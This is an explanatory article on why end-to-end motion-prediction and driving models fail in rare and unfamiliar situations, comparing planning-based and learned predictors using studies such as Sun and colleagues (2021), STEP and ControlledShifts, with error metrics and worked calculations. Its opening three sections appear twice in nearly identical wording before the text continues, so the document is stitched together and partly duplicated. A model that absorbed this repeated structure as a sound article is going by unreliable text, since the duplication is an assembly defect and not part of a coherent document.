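# Why end-to-end robot prediction and driving models fail in rare situations

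## What do these models do, and what counts as a rare situation?

Motion prediction is the task of forecasting where people, vehicles and other moving things will be over the next few seconds. A robot that works around people needs these forecasts to plan its own motion. For example, a driverless car has to anticipate whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, and a robot arm at a workbench has to anticipate where a worker's hand will go next. Most of the research is about driving. In *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the large public datasets available for driving and to the similarity of roads, whereas homes, factories and the robots that work in them vary far more.

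A driverless car is travelling along a main road. Ahead, a car with a human driver is approaching a stop sign on a side road that joins from the right. Driverless cars have traditionally handled such a scene in stages. Perception turns camera images and laser measurements into a list of objects with their positions and speeds, including the other car and the stop sign 20 metres in front of it. Prediction uses the list to forecast the other car's trajectory, meaning its position at each of a series of time steps. The planner then chooses the driverless car's own trajectory. The driverless car can keep its speed if the other car is forecast to stop at the line, but should brake if the other car is forecast to roll into the junction. A controller converts the chosen trajectory into steering and braking.

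An end-to-end model is a neural network trained as one piece to map observations to a trajectory, without hand-written rules in between. These models differ in how much of the driving chain they replace. An end-to-end predictor replaces only the middle. It takes recent positions and a map and outputs the other car's future trajectory. An end-to-end planner can replace everything down to the controller. In the Waymo benchmark *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the planner takes images from eight cameras, the car's own recent motion and a routing command, and outputs the car's path for the next five seconds. Such a planner doesn't have to produce an explicit forecast for the car at the stop sign.

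When a staged system brakes for no reason, an engineer can check whether perception or prediction went wrong. But a list of positions and speeds leaves out details such as a driver's turned head, which a network that works directly from images can use. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) reserves "end-to-end" for models that start from raw sensor data. The wider sense also includes networks that start from such lists. It is more useful for studying rare situations because both kinds of network have to learn from examples, rather than from a written rule, that cars stop at stop signs.

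### Two uses of planning

"Planning" has two meanings in this literature. The planner chooses the robot's own motion, while a planning-based predictor forecasts another person's motion on the assumption that they will move in the way that best serves their goals.

To predict what a car approaching a stop sign will do, engineers first list what a driver plausibly cares about: keeping near the speed limit, accelerating gently, staying clear of other cars, and reaching a short-term goal. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) places that goal at the stop sign whenever the car could reach the sign within the forecast period at the speed limit. Stopping at the line then scores better than running past it, so the predictor forecasts a stop before the brake lights come on.

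Formally, each trajectory ξ has a vector of features f(ξ), and a vector of weights θ turns the features into a single cost:

C(ξ) = θ · f(ξ)

Rudenko and colleagues call the method forward planning if engineers set the weights by hand, and inverse planning if an algorithm estimates them from recordings. Inverse planning is better known as inverse reinforcement learning, and it infers from observed behaviour the costs that a person seems to be minimising. Real drivers do not minimise anything exactly, so Ziebart, Maas and colleagues gave the method a probabilistic form in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the version that Sun and colleagues use, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(−βC(ξ)), where β expresses how consistently people choose the lowest-cost option. With β = 1, a trajectory whose cost is 2 units lower than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable,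 but the higher-cost one remains possible. Training adjusts θ until the recorded trajectories are as probable as the features allow.

The robot's own planner may similarly follow rules or optimise an objective, or it may be a network. Engineers usually train such networks by imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert, usually a human driver. Wang and colleagues point out that a predictor normally offers several possible futures while a learned planner chooses one, but that the distinction is not strict in practice because engineers also use a forecasting network's output as the robot's decision.

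Any kind of predictor can supply forecasts to any kind of planner. Evidence that planning-based predictors still forecast other people's behavior well in unfamiliar places therefore does not show that a rule-based planner would steer the robot better there.

### Capacity, inductive bias and the order of events

The capacity of a type of model is the number of input-output rules it can represent. A planning-based predictor with a handful of weights has little capacity. Its weights can describe a hurried driver or a cautious one, but not a driver who acts for reasons missing from the feature list. A neural network with millions of weights can represent the hurried and cautious drivers, as well as preferences that nobody listed, such as how much room people like to leave around themselves. It can also represent a rule like "cars in this lane turn left", which holds at only one junction.

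Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make a model favour some rules over others before it has any data. A planning-based predictor has a strong bias, the assumption that people pursue goals at low cost. Wang and colleagues note that neural networks have biases too. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, favour outputs that change smoothly. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image or map, favour local patterns that mean the same thing wherever they occur. These are reasonable assumptions about motion and space, but they don't cover why a driver would stop.

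The earliest predictors took even less account of people's reasons and extended a person's current speed and direction by the laws of motion. Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, instead assumed that people walk efficiently towards a destination. They described walking as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of states, actions and costs, and learned the costs from features of the surroundings. Because the costs depend on features rather than locations, the method could also work in rearranged rooms and entirely different environments. A robot could use the forecasts to weigh its own travel time against getting in people's way. Planning-based prediction probably came before end-to-end prediction because there were not yet enough recordings to predict well without an assumption about goals.

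Public driving datasets, such as nuScenes, Argoverse and Waymo's, standardised how researchers test forecasts. By the time of Rudenko and colleagues' survey, work on predictors that learn patterns from data was growing fast. Two years later, Sun and colleagues wrote that end-to-end models dominated the forecasting leaderboards. Wang and colleagues attribute this success to the networks' ability to learn complex relations among road users and roads without hand-designed features. They describe older methods as laborious to set up and too limited in what they could represent.

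They add that the older methods perform worse in unforeseen scenes, which seems to conflict with the claim that planning-based predictors generalize well. I think the two statements concern different kinds of novelty.

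## What do these models do, and what counts as a rare situation?

Motion prediction means forecasting where people, vehicles and other moving things will be over the next few seconds. A robot that shares its space with people needs these forecasts to choose its own motion. A driverless car has to anticipate whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, and a robot arm at a workbench has to anticipate where a colleague's hand will go next. Most of the research concerns driving. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to large public datasets and to the similarity between roads; homes and factories vary far more, as do the robots that work in them.

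A driverless car is travelling along a main road. Ahead, a human driver is approaching a stop sign on a side road that joins from the right. Driverless cars have traditionally handled such a scene in stages. Perception turns camera images and laser measurements into a list of objects, including the other car's position and speed and the stop sign 20 metres in front of it. Prediction uses the list to forecast the other car's trajectory, which is its position at each of a series of time steps. The planner then chooses the driverless car's own trajectory. It can hold its speed if the forecast shows the other car stopping at the line, but should brake if the forecast shows it rolling into the junction. A controller converts the chosen trajectory into steering and braking.

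An end-to-end model is a neural network trained as a whole to map observations to a trajectory, without hand-written rules in between. An end-to-end predictor replaces only the middle of the chain, taking recent positions and a map and outputting the other car's future trajectory. An end-to-end planner can replace everything down to the controller. In Waymo's *WOD-E2E* benchmark (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the planner takes images from eight cameras, the car's own recent motion and a routing command, and outputs the car's path for the next five seconds. Such a planner doesn't have to produce an explicit forecast for the car at the stop sign.

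When a staged system brakes for no reason, an engineer can check whether perception or prediction went wrong. But a network that works directly from images can use details that a list of positions and speeds leaves out, such as a driver's turned head. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) reserves "end-to-end" for models that start from raw sensor data. The wider sense is more useful for thinking about rare situations because, whether or not a network starts from raw sensor data, nobody has written down that cars halt at stop signs, and the network has to learn it from examples.

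### Two uses of planning

"Planning" has two meanings in this literature. The planner chooses the robot's own motion, while a planning-based predictor forecasts another person's motion by assuming the person will move in the way that best serves their goals.

For the car at the stop sign, the engineers first list what a driver plausibly cares about: staying near the speed limit, accelerating gently, keeping clear of other cars, and reaching a short-term goal. In *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021) place that goal at a stop sign whenever the car, driving at the speed limit, could reach the sign within the forecast period. Stopping at the line then scores better than driving past it, so the predictor can forecast a stop before the brake lights come on.

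Formally, each trajectory ξ has a vector of features f(ξ), and a vector of weights θ turns the features into a single cost:

C(ξ) = θ · f(ξ)

Rudenko and colleagues call the method forward planning if engineers define the cost by hand, and inverse planning if an algorithm estimates it from recordings. Inverse planning is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from observed behaviour the costs that a person seems to be minimising. Real drivers do not minimise anything exactly, so Ziebart, Maas and colleagues gave the method a probabilistic form in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the version that Sun and colleagues use, a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(−βC(ξ)), where β expresses how consistently people choose the lowest-cost option. With β = 1, a trajectory whose cost is 2 units lower than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable,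 but the higher-cost one remains possible. Training adjusts θ until the recorded trajectories are as probable as the features allow.

The robot's own planner may follow rules or optimise an objective in much the same way, or it may be a network. Engineers often train network planners by imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert, usually a human driver. Wang and colleagues point out that a predictor normally outputs several possible futures, while a learned planner often outputs only one. In practice the distinction is not always clear, because engineers also use the output of a network built for forecasting as the robot's decision.

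Any kind of planner can use forecasts from any kind of predictor. Evidence that planning-based predictors still forecast other people well in unfamiliar places therefore does not show that a rule-based planner would steer the robot better there.

### Capacity, inductive bias and the rise of end-to-end models

The capacity of a type of model is the number of different input-output rules it can represent. A planning-based predictor with a few weights has little capacity. Its weights can be set to describe a hurried driver or a cautious one, but not a driver whose reasons are missing from the feature list. A neural network with millions of weights can represent the hurried and cautious drivers, and also subtleties that nobody listed, such as how much room people like to leave around themselves. It can also represent a rule that holds at only one junction, such as "cars in this lane turn left".

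Inductive bias is the set of assumptions, built into a model before it has any data, that make it more likely to learn some rules than others. A planning-based predictor has a strong bias that is easy to state: people pursue goals efficiently. Neural networks also have biases. Wang and colleagues note that recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, favour outputs that change smoothly. Convolutional networks, which pass the same small filter over every part of an image or map, favour local patterns that mean the same thing wherever they occur. These are reasonable assumptions about motion and space, but they don't cover why a driver would stop.

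The earliest predictors extended a person's current motion by the laws of physics, without modelling the person's reasons for moving. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) instead assumed that people move efficiently towards a destination. They described walking as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of states, actions and costs, and learned the costs from features of the surroundings. Because the costs depended on features rather than particular locations, the method could carry over to rearranged rooms and entirely different places. A robot could then use the forecasts to weigh its own travel time against getting in people's way. Planning-based prediction probably came before end-to-end prediction because an assumption about people's goals can substitute for recordings that don't exist yet.

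Public driving datasets such as nuScenes, Argoverse and Waymo's supplied recordings and standardised how researchers test forecasts, and by 2021 end-to-end models led the forecasting leaderboards. Wang and colleagues attribute this success to the networks' ability to find intricate relations among road users and roads without much hand-engineering, whereas the older methods needed many handwritten rules and were still not expressive enough. They add that the older methods degrade in unforeseen scenes, which seems to conflict with the claim that planning-based predictors generalise well. The two claims may concern different kinds of novelty. A planning-based predictor may handle a new street layout because drivers' goals stay the same, but fail when a police officer waves traffic through a stop sign, because that overrides the goal the engineers wrote down.

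### How researchers score a forecast

The usual score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between predicted and actual positions. For a forecast of T time steps, with ŝₜ the predicted and sₜ the actual position at step t,

ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ŝₜ − sₜ‖

Suppose the other car stays stopped at the line for three seconds, but the model predicted it would roll forward at 4 metres per second. If we compare the predicted and actual positions every tenth of a second, the error grows from 0.4 m at the first step to 12 m at the last, and the ADE is 6.2 m.

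Many predictors output several candidate trajectories, and benchmarks often report minADE, the ADE of only the most accurate one. A predictor that gives five futures in which a car drives on and one in which it stops can score very well when the car stops, even if it gave the stop almost no probability. Wang and colleagues list variants that penalise low confidence in the right candidate. ADE has a different weakness when the trajectory is the robot's own. It measures distance from what the recorded driver did, so it penalises a model for slowing down where the driver steered left, even though both may have been fine.

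All these scores are open-loop, meaning that they compare a model's output with a recording. A closed-loop test executes the output, which changes the model's next input. Suppose an end-to-end planner brakes slightly late for a stop sign. In an open-loop test, the error at each moment is small because the next input comes from the recording, where the human driver braked on time. In a closed-loop test, the car gets too close to the line while still going too fast, perhaps reaching a position that no human driver in the training data was ever in. Forecasting benchmarks also tend to supply error-free positions for every vehicle, which real perception does not.

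### Rare, unfamiliar and unusual

A tail event is a situation that occurs very rarely in the distribution the training data came from. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that never occurs in that distribution, or occurs with negligible probability. Suppose all the recordings come from one town where people drive on the right. A car reversing away from a stop sign, which might happen once in a million approaches, is a tail event there, while traffic on the left is out of distribution. More recording in the same town would eventually capture the reversing car, but not left-hand traffic.

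The line between rare and out-of-distribution situations is harder to see with a finite dataset. A set of 100,000 recorded approaches has about a 90% chance of including no reversing car, and the network then has no examples to learn from, just as it has none of driving on the left. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a model may predict poorly on rare inputs even when the training and test distributions are identical, and that the field has no agreed definition of "out-of-distribution".

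A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. The inputs may change while the right answer for each input stays the same, as when engineers train a drone's vision on daytime images and fly it at night (covariate shift). The frequency of the answers may change, as when engineers use a pedestrian detector in a country with more pedestrians (label shift). The relation between inputs and answers may also change, as when a model predicts traffic in a town where drivers habitually roll through stop signs (concept shift). A shift can make a scarce situation common without introducing a new kind of situation.

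Researchers often don't distinguish long-tail from out-of-distribution cases. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes long-tail examples as commonly out-of-distribution. In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) call their test long-tail, but they make its cases out-of-distribution by withholding certain combinations of driving contexts from training. A leading model did 5.0% worse on the withheld combinations in one version of the test and 14.7% worse in another.

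Other work defines the tail by difficulty. *SAIL* (2026) uses three attributes: the error of an existing predictor, the risk of collision, and the complexity of the motion. This is a sensible way to find cases worth studying, but if the tail is defined as the cases where a predictor has large errors, then the claim that predictors fail in the tail is circular for any predictor similar to the one used in the definition. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring rarity and difficulty separately, because the two can overlap but don't always. For example, an empty motorway at dawn may be rare in a dataset but easy to predict.

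How rare a scene is also depends on how detailed its description is. "A car at a stop sign" is common, but "a car at a stop sign at dusk with a cyclist on its left" is much less common, and with enough detail every scene is unique. Xia and colleagues use a pattern that combines the objects in view, their rough positions and the motion that follows, and they count how often the pattern's parts occur.

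None of these counts has to match what people find unusual. Stopped cars are a common sight on the road, but cars standing still or creeping at stop signs and in congestion were relatively rare in the driving data that Sun and colleagues used. A network has only the snippets in its training set, not the years on the road that shape a driver's sense of what is ordinary.

### How an average hides the tail

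Xia and colleagues write the average error R of a model f as a sum over patterns z, with p(z) the frequency of a pattern and r(z) the model's mean error on it:

R(f) = Σ p(z) · r(z)

A pattern with a tiny p(z) can have an enormous r(z) and barely move the total. Xu and colleagues put the frequency of their long-tail scenarios in daily driving at less than 0.03%. Taking that figure as the share of rare cases, suppose a predictor has an error of 7 m on them and 0.4 m on all the others:

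0.9997 × 0.4 m + 0.0003 × 7 m ≈ 0.402 m

The rare failures add two millimetres to the average error. Removing them would improve the score about as much as reducing the error in common cases by half a percent. A competing model with an error of 0.39 m on common cases and 20 m on rare ones would average 0.396 m and rank higher.

Training also minimises an average, so rare cases have little influence on it too. They have more influence when the loss squares the distances, as the trajectory loss of Xia and colleagues does. In the example, the rare cases make up about 0.5% of the plain average and about 8% of the squared one, so the common cases still have most of the influence.

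Even at 0.03% of cases, rare situations come up regularly on the road. If each case is a five-second stretch, a car meets a rare one about once every four and a half hours of driving.

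## What happened when the two kinds of predictor met new situations?

Scores from ordinary driving can't show how well a predictor works somewhere new, so a test needs data that deliberately differ from the training data. In a 2021 study presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, Sun and colleagues trained an end-to-end predictor and a planning-based one on the same recordings, then tested both on new roundabout exits, on new maps and on histories with altered positions. In all three tests, the end-to-end predictor was more accurate than the planning-based one on familiar data but less accurate after the shift. As far as they knew, nobody had made this comparison before.

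### The two predictors

The recordings came from INTERACTION, a public dataset of real traffic in which vehicles must respond closely to one another. Each example contains 10 time steps of history and 30 steps of future motion for one target vehicle. Both predictors also received the target's reference path, the line along the road that the vehicle will follow, including the exit it will take from a roundabout.

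The end-to-end predictor adapts Social LSTM, an earlier network for forecasting pedestrians' movements in crowds. A long short-term memory (LSTM) module, a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of a sequence, processes each vehicle's history. Pooling layers then combine the summaries so that one vehicle's motion can affect the forecast for another. For each future step, the network outputs an expected position on two axes and an uncertainty on each. Training makes the recorded positions as probable as possible.

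The planning-based predictor uses the weighted cost C(ξ) = θ · f(ξ) from the previous section, with six features. Each is a sum over the time steps t of a trajectory:

| What drivers care about | Quantity summed over time |
|---|---|
| Speed | (vₜ − v_limit)² |
| Following traffic | (gap to the car in front − recommended gap)² |
| Gentle acceleration | aₜ² |
| Smooth acceleration | ((aₜ − aₜ₋₁)/Δt)² |
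| Distance from others | exp(−Δx²/l² − Δy²/w²), for each nearby vehicle |
| Goal | squared distance to the goal |

The recommended gap comes from the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers follow one another. In the distance feature, Δx and Δy are the separations along and across the road, and l and w are the target's length and width. A vehicle one car length ahead adds e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, while a vehicle two car lengths ahead adds only about 0.02. A vehicle one car width to the side also adds 0.37. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers may worry more about hitting something in front than something beside them, but the distance formula cannot represent that difference, even with more data.

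A driver's best move depends on what other drivers do, so the predictor starts with the most distant vehicle and works inwards to the target. It assumes that the most distant vehicle keeps its speed, applies the intelligent driver model to vehicles that follow one another, and uses the learned cost for the rest.

The weights come from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Given a set D of recorded trajectories ξᵢ, the method looks for the θ that maximises

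log P(D | θ) = Σᵢ log [ exp(−βC(ξᵢ)) / ∫ exp(−βC(ξ̃)) dξ̃ ]

The numerator is large when the recorded trajectory has a low cost. The denominator adds up the same quantity over every trajectory ξ̃ that the driver could have taken. Without it, the method could make the recordings cheap by shrinking all the weights to zero, which would explain nothing. With it, a recorded trajectory has to be cheap compared with the alternatives. Differentiating with respect to θ gives the learning rule

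∇ log P(D | θ) = β Σᵢ ( E[f(ξ)] − f(ξᵢ) )

where E[f(ξ)] is the average feature vector that the current weights predict. Suppose a driver can stop at the line by braking gently, with an acceleration feature of 30, or sharply, with 60, and all other features are equal. If β = 1 and the weight is 0.05, the costs are 1.5 and 3, and gentle braking has a probability of 82%. If 90% of the recorded drivers braked gently, the weights predict more harsh braking than people showed, so the weight on acceleration rises. It settles at about 0.073, where the predicted share is also 90%. Many probability distributions would match the recorded averages in this way. The exponential one has the greatest entropy among them, which means that it assumes the least beyond those averages.

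### Three shifts

In the first experiment, the target left a roundabout by the same exit in every training example, while the test examples covered all the exits. In the second, the training data covered all the exits on that map, and the test data came from other maps. In the third, the training data covered all the maps, and the researchers added random numbers to the observed histories at test time. These changes are milder than they sound, because a forecast covers only 30 steps and the predictor already has the path. A new map mostly changes the arrangement of lanes and vehicles around the target.

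The table gives the ADE in metres. "Familiar" means validation data from the same distribution as the training data.

| Test | LSTM, familiar | LSTM, shifted | Planning, familiar | Planning, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exits | 0.527 | 2.965 | 0.721 | 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.367 | 1.691 | 0.822 | 1.063 |
| Altered history | 0.356 | 7.086 | 0.819 | 1.043 |

On familiar data, the LSTM's error was 27% to 57% lower than the planning model's. After the shifts, the LSTM's error was 4.6 to 20 times as high as on familiar data, while the planning model's error rose by 11% to 29%.

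Some of the LSTM's largest errors came on familiar roads. Many involved stopped or creeping vehicles, which were relatively rare in the recordings and which the LSTM predicted would move on. The planning model handled these cases well. On the unfamiliar exits, the LSTM predicted sharp turns towards the exit from its training data, or paths through obstacles. On new maps, it also predicted paths that left the road.

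The planning model made other mistakes. Some recordings had the wrong reference path attached, and the model followed it, as it would follow a faulty map on a real road. Sometimes its forecasts looked unnatural, either because the feature list lacked something that drivers care about or because the optimiser had found a poor solution. The altered histories gave the model wrong estimates of speed and direction, so it could forecast that a vehicle would move much more slowly than it really did.

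Sun and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failures to its high capacity and to the way training selects among the rules the network can represent. They also tried four ways to switch to the planning model when the LSTM seemed to be failing.

### How much of the gap comes from the design?

The reference path mattered more than any other choice in the study. The planning model measured position as distance along the path and deviation from it, and its forecasts always followed the path. It could misjudge a vehicle's speed, but it could predict the wrong exit only if the path was wrong. The LSTM also received the path, but only as another input, and nothing forced its forecasts to stay near it.

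In the first experiment, all the training paths led to the same exit, so the LSTM could fit its 1,948 examples without using the path. The planning model had the rule "follow the path" built in, so its stability on new exits shows the value of that rule but is little evidence of whether an assumption about drivers' goals helps. On a real road, the robot would also have to work out which exit the driver wants, and a planning model that picked the wrong one would also make a large error.

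Later work on traffic simulation suggests that lane-based coordinates can help a learned model too. *Path Diffuser* (2025) describes a generative network that produces trajectories for simulated vehicles, guided by candidate trajectories in these coordinates. When the researchers altered the map, the candidates still followed the lanes, while a variant that relied on a compressed description of trajectories often produced straight paths that no longer fitted the road.

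The new-map experiment is the most convincing of the three. Its 39,764 training examples included every exit of the roundabout, so the LSTM could reduce its training error by learning what the path meant. Its error on the new map still rose to 4.6 times its level in familiar situations. But the planning model's advantage after the shift was much smaller here than in the other experiments, 1.063 m against 1.691 m.

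The third experiment tested "noise" in a strange way. The random numbers had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, presumably in metres, so about 95% of them lay between 0.3 and 0.7. They shifted nearly every position about half a metre in the same direction, with a little scatter, whereas sensor noise usually scatters measurements around the true position.

The effect of the noise on the LSTM depends on whether the researchers added it before or after centring all positions on the target's current one. If they added it before, most of the offset cancelled because the current position had moved with the rest, leaving about 0.14 m of scatter between any past position and the current one. If they added it after, the current position, which had been exactly zero in every training example, was half a metre off on each axis. In that case, the 7 m error, the largest figure in the study,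 would mostly reflect a broken input convention and be the least informative about driving.

Both predictors were also basic, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The LSTM predicts each future position as a single bell curve. If a vehicle might either stop or drive on, one bell curve can't represent both outcomes, and the best fit may be centred between the two. This could explain part of the LSTM's trouble with stopped vehicles. Newer end-to-end predictors avoid this limitation by outputting several candidate trajectories.

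The researchers did not measure what a robot would do with the forecasts either. A 3 m error may not matter if it puts a distant vehicle on the far verge, but a smaller error could make the robot pull out in front of a car that isn't stopping. Lower ADE is therefore weak evidence of safer driving. Sun and colleagues defended the basic predictors by arguing that better architectures, more varied training data and better training can always improve an end-to-end model, but are unlikely to remove its problems with unfamiliar situations.

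### Modern forecasters on unfamiliar data

Tests of newer networks mostly support that expectation, although error usually increases less. *UniTraj* (2024) found that performance dropped considerably when models moved to new datasets or cities. Wang and colleagues describe the field's datasets as silos and note that even the leading ones hold only 250,000 to 480,000 sequences each.

Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, ran a test close to the roundabout experiment. They trained four modern forecasters on Argoverse 2, a large dataset recorded mostly in the United States, and tested them on German roundabouts from a dataset called rounD. The test scenes showed a vehicle at the entrance that could either yield to one already inside or go first. For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks on rounD itself, and they also fine-tuned the Argoverse versions on a small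 part of rounD. The errors in metres are for the best of six forecasts:

| Model | Argoverse 2 only | Fine-tuned on rounD | rounD only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 3.059 | 1.817 | 1.735 |
| FJMP | 5.813 | 2.608 | 2.022 |
| AutoBot | 5.004 | 1.876 | 1.646 |
| Wayformer | 3.211 | 1.272 | 1.359 |

Without any German data, the networks' errors were 1.8 to 3 times those of the locally trained versions. Fine-tuning took a twentieth of the training epochs and removed most of the difference, or all of it for Wayformer. The networks had evidently learned a lot about traffic that was useful in Germany, but they needed some local examples to apply it.

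The models trained without German data made larger distance errors, but their forecasts still separated drivers who yielded from drivers who went first. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.966 and 0.984, almost as well as the models trained in Germany. They did this even when their predicted positions were metres out, and for a robot waiting at the roundabout, who goes first may matter more than exact positions. The probabilities they assigned to these outcomes were poor, but so were those from most of the locally trained models.

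In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained three forecasters on Waymo's motion dataset and tested them on Argoverse 2, then did the reverse. A jump in error between the datasets doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in the model, because the new dataset may be harder. Two of the forecasters, QCNet and Forecast-MAE, represent trajectories as sequences of points. The third, the researchers' own EP, represents them as polynomials, so it can only produce smooth curves. EP has about 345,000 parameters, compared with 7.6 million for QCNet.

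QCNet's best-of-six error doubled from 0.344 m on Waymo, where it was trained, to 0.695 m on Argoverse 2. A QCNet trained on Argoverse 2 has an error of 0.400 m there, so about 0.06 m of the increase comes with the harder dataset. The transferred model's error is 74% higher than that of the model trained on Argoverse 2. For the version of EP that transferred better, the error on Argoverse 2 is 0.611 m for the transferred model and 0.491 m for the one trained there, a difference of 24%.

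EP's results resemble the planning model's in one respect. When trained and tested on Argoverse 2, this version of EP had a 29% higher error for a single forecast than QCNet, but its accuracy fell less when the data changed. However, EP constrains the shape of a trajectory rather than reasoning about goals.

Its transfer also depended heavily on the direction. EP's single-forecast error fell by 2 cm when the model moved from Argoverse 2 to Waymo. In the other direction, the error rose by 64 cm, or 78%, even though the Waymo training set was more than twice as large. Yao and colleagues leave the explanation open, but they suspect that their Waymo examples were too easy. They had lengthened the Waymo histories from about one second to five to match the other dataset, which may have put the difficult manoeuvre into the part that the model observes. Argoverse 2 also has noisier measurements.

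Moving to another dataset changes the cameras, the maps and the way the curators picked scenes at once. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, avoided this by dividing about 45,000 Waymo scenes. They withheld about 15% for testing, using one of three criteria to choose them: many irrelevant road users, which the researchers then removed; high relevance to safety; or an unusual road layout. Four transformer networks, which learn which parts of their input to combine, had final-position errors 8% to 37% higher on the withheld scenes than on familiar ones. With a random division, the average change was under 1%.

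The unusual layouts were mostly long, straight, fast roads with few crossings, which ought to be easy. They were easier for a naive network that used only the vehicle's own past motion, and its final error fell by 5%. The four transformers, however, had larger errors there than on the complex junctions in their training data. Unfamiliarity can therefore make even a simple scene harder for an end-to-end model.

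The naive network lost little accuracy under most of the shifts, but it was inaccurate to begin with. Its final errors on the withheld scenes were between 7.7 and 12.8 m, compared with 2.4 to 5.5 m for the transformers. The kind of reversal that Sun and colleagues found appeared in only one of the twelve comparisons of average error (ADE). On unusual layouts, AutoBot's ADE rose to 2.783 m, slightly above the naive network's 2.709 m. This case deserves little weight because AutoBot's ADE was also suspiciously high on familiar scenes, where it almost equalled its final error. The naive network also had no map and no representation of a goal, so it can't represent planning-based predictors.

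End-to-end planners, which plan the robot's own path, have the same problem. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a test of SparseDrive, a planner that works from camera images. When SparseDrive was trained only on recordings from Boston, its planned paths differed from the human driver's by 0.61 m in Boston and by 1.06 to 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The share of planned paths that would have hit something rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. The test was open-loop. It also didn't include a version of the planner trained in Singapore, so some of the difference may come from harder streets.

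### Perturbed inputs

Ordinary noise in the input changes the error of modern forecasters only slightly. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, added Gaussian noise to the input trajectories of two networks trained on nuScenes. At the stronger of two noise levels, the best-of-ten error changed by 1.5% for one network and 2.1% for the other, or about 2 cm. The twentyfold increase in the 2021 LSTM study therefore looks like a result of its offset or its simple network, not a general property of end-to-end prediction.

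The same researchers also found that forecasts were sensitive to vehicles that shouldn't matter. For scenes from Waymo's dataset, human annotators had marked which road users affected the driver's behaviour. Removing the others should not have changed the forecast, but it changed the error of two networks by 13% and 17% on average. Some forecasts improved and others got worse. In a related test on nuScenes, the vehicles that were useful differed between copies of one network that varied only in their random starting point, nearly as much as if the vehicles had been picked at random.

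Deliberate attacks do far more damage than noise. An adversarial attack uses a model's gradients to find a small change in a vehicle's past motion that makes the forecast as wrong as possible. Schumann and colleagues limited the changes to 25 cm and attacked models trained on the German roundabouts. Wayformer's error rose from 1.36 m to 10.18 m and AutoBot's from 1.65 m to 14.48 m. ADAPT's rose only from 1.74 m to 1.82 m, so end-to-end models can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to these attacks.

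The researchers conclude that an attacker wouldn't need access to the model in the car, because changes computed against one network harmed the others' predictions just as badly. However, raising the limit on those changes from 25 cm to a metre made almost no difference to Wayformer or AutoBot, which is surprising if the attack itself was causing the damage. These two networks may instead have been reacting to something all the altered inputs had in common, such as the smoothing that the procedure applies to every altered trajectory. Testing them on trajectories that were only smoothed would settle this.

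### A modern planning-based predictor

None of these tests includes a planning-based predictor, so they can't show whether its performance would have stayed steady. The closest recent comparison is in *GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025). *GoIRL* keeps maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning but replaces the six hand-written features with a neural network, which assigns a reward to each cell of a grid laid over the road. The method samples routes with high total reward, and a second network turns them into trajectories. The system has about 3.6 million parameters in total.

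GoIRL avoids much of the accuracy loss that the planning model had in 2021. The Argoverse leaderboard's main score combines final error with confidence, and lower is better. An ensemble of GoIRL models scored 1.695, QCNet scored 1.693, and the best model in the comparison scored 1.682.

To test generalisation, Pei and colleagues took recorded scenes and marked part of the road ahead as closed. GoIRL's forecasts moved to the routes that were still open, while DSP's continued into the closed section, even though DSP, an end-to-end predictor, also receives the drivable area. This is consistent with GoIRL planning new routes for each scene. But the evidence is a few pictured examples. The researchers did not measure error over a large set of altered scenes, and they chose a change that suits a method built around drivable space.

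The older model was steady partly because Sun and colleagues wrote the stop sign into it as a goal, whereas GoIRL has to infer from data where a driver is heading. Pei and colleagues report that GoIRL's failures include cases where a stationary or slow-moving vehicle is poorly observed.

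## Why can a model fit its data and still learn the wrong rule?

Low error on familiar data shows that a network has learned some rule that works there, but not which rule. Sun and colleagues suggest two causes for the failures of end-to-end predictors in unfamiliar situations. First, a large network has the capacity to represent many rules that fit the recordings, including some that rest on accidental correlations, and the recordings alone can't show which rule is right. Second, training tends to make the network rely on any easy correlation that gets most examples right.

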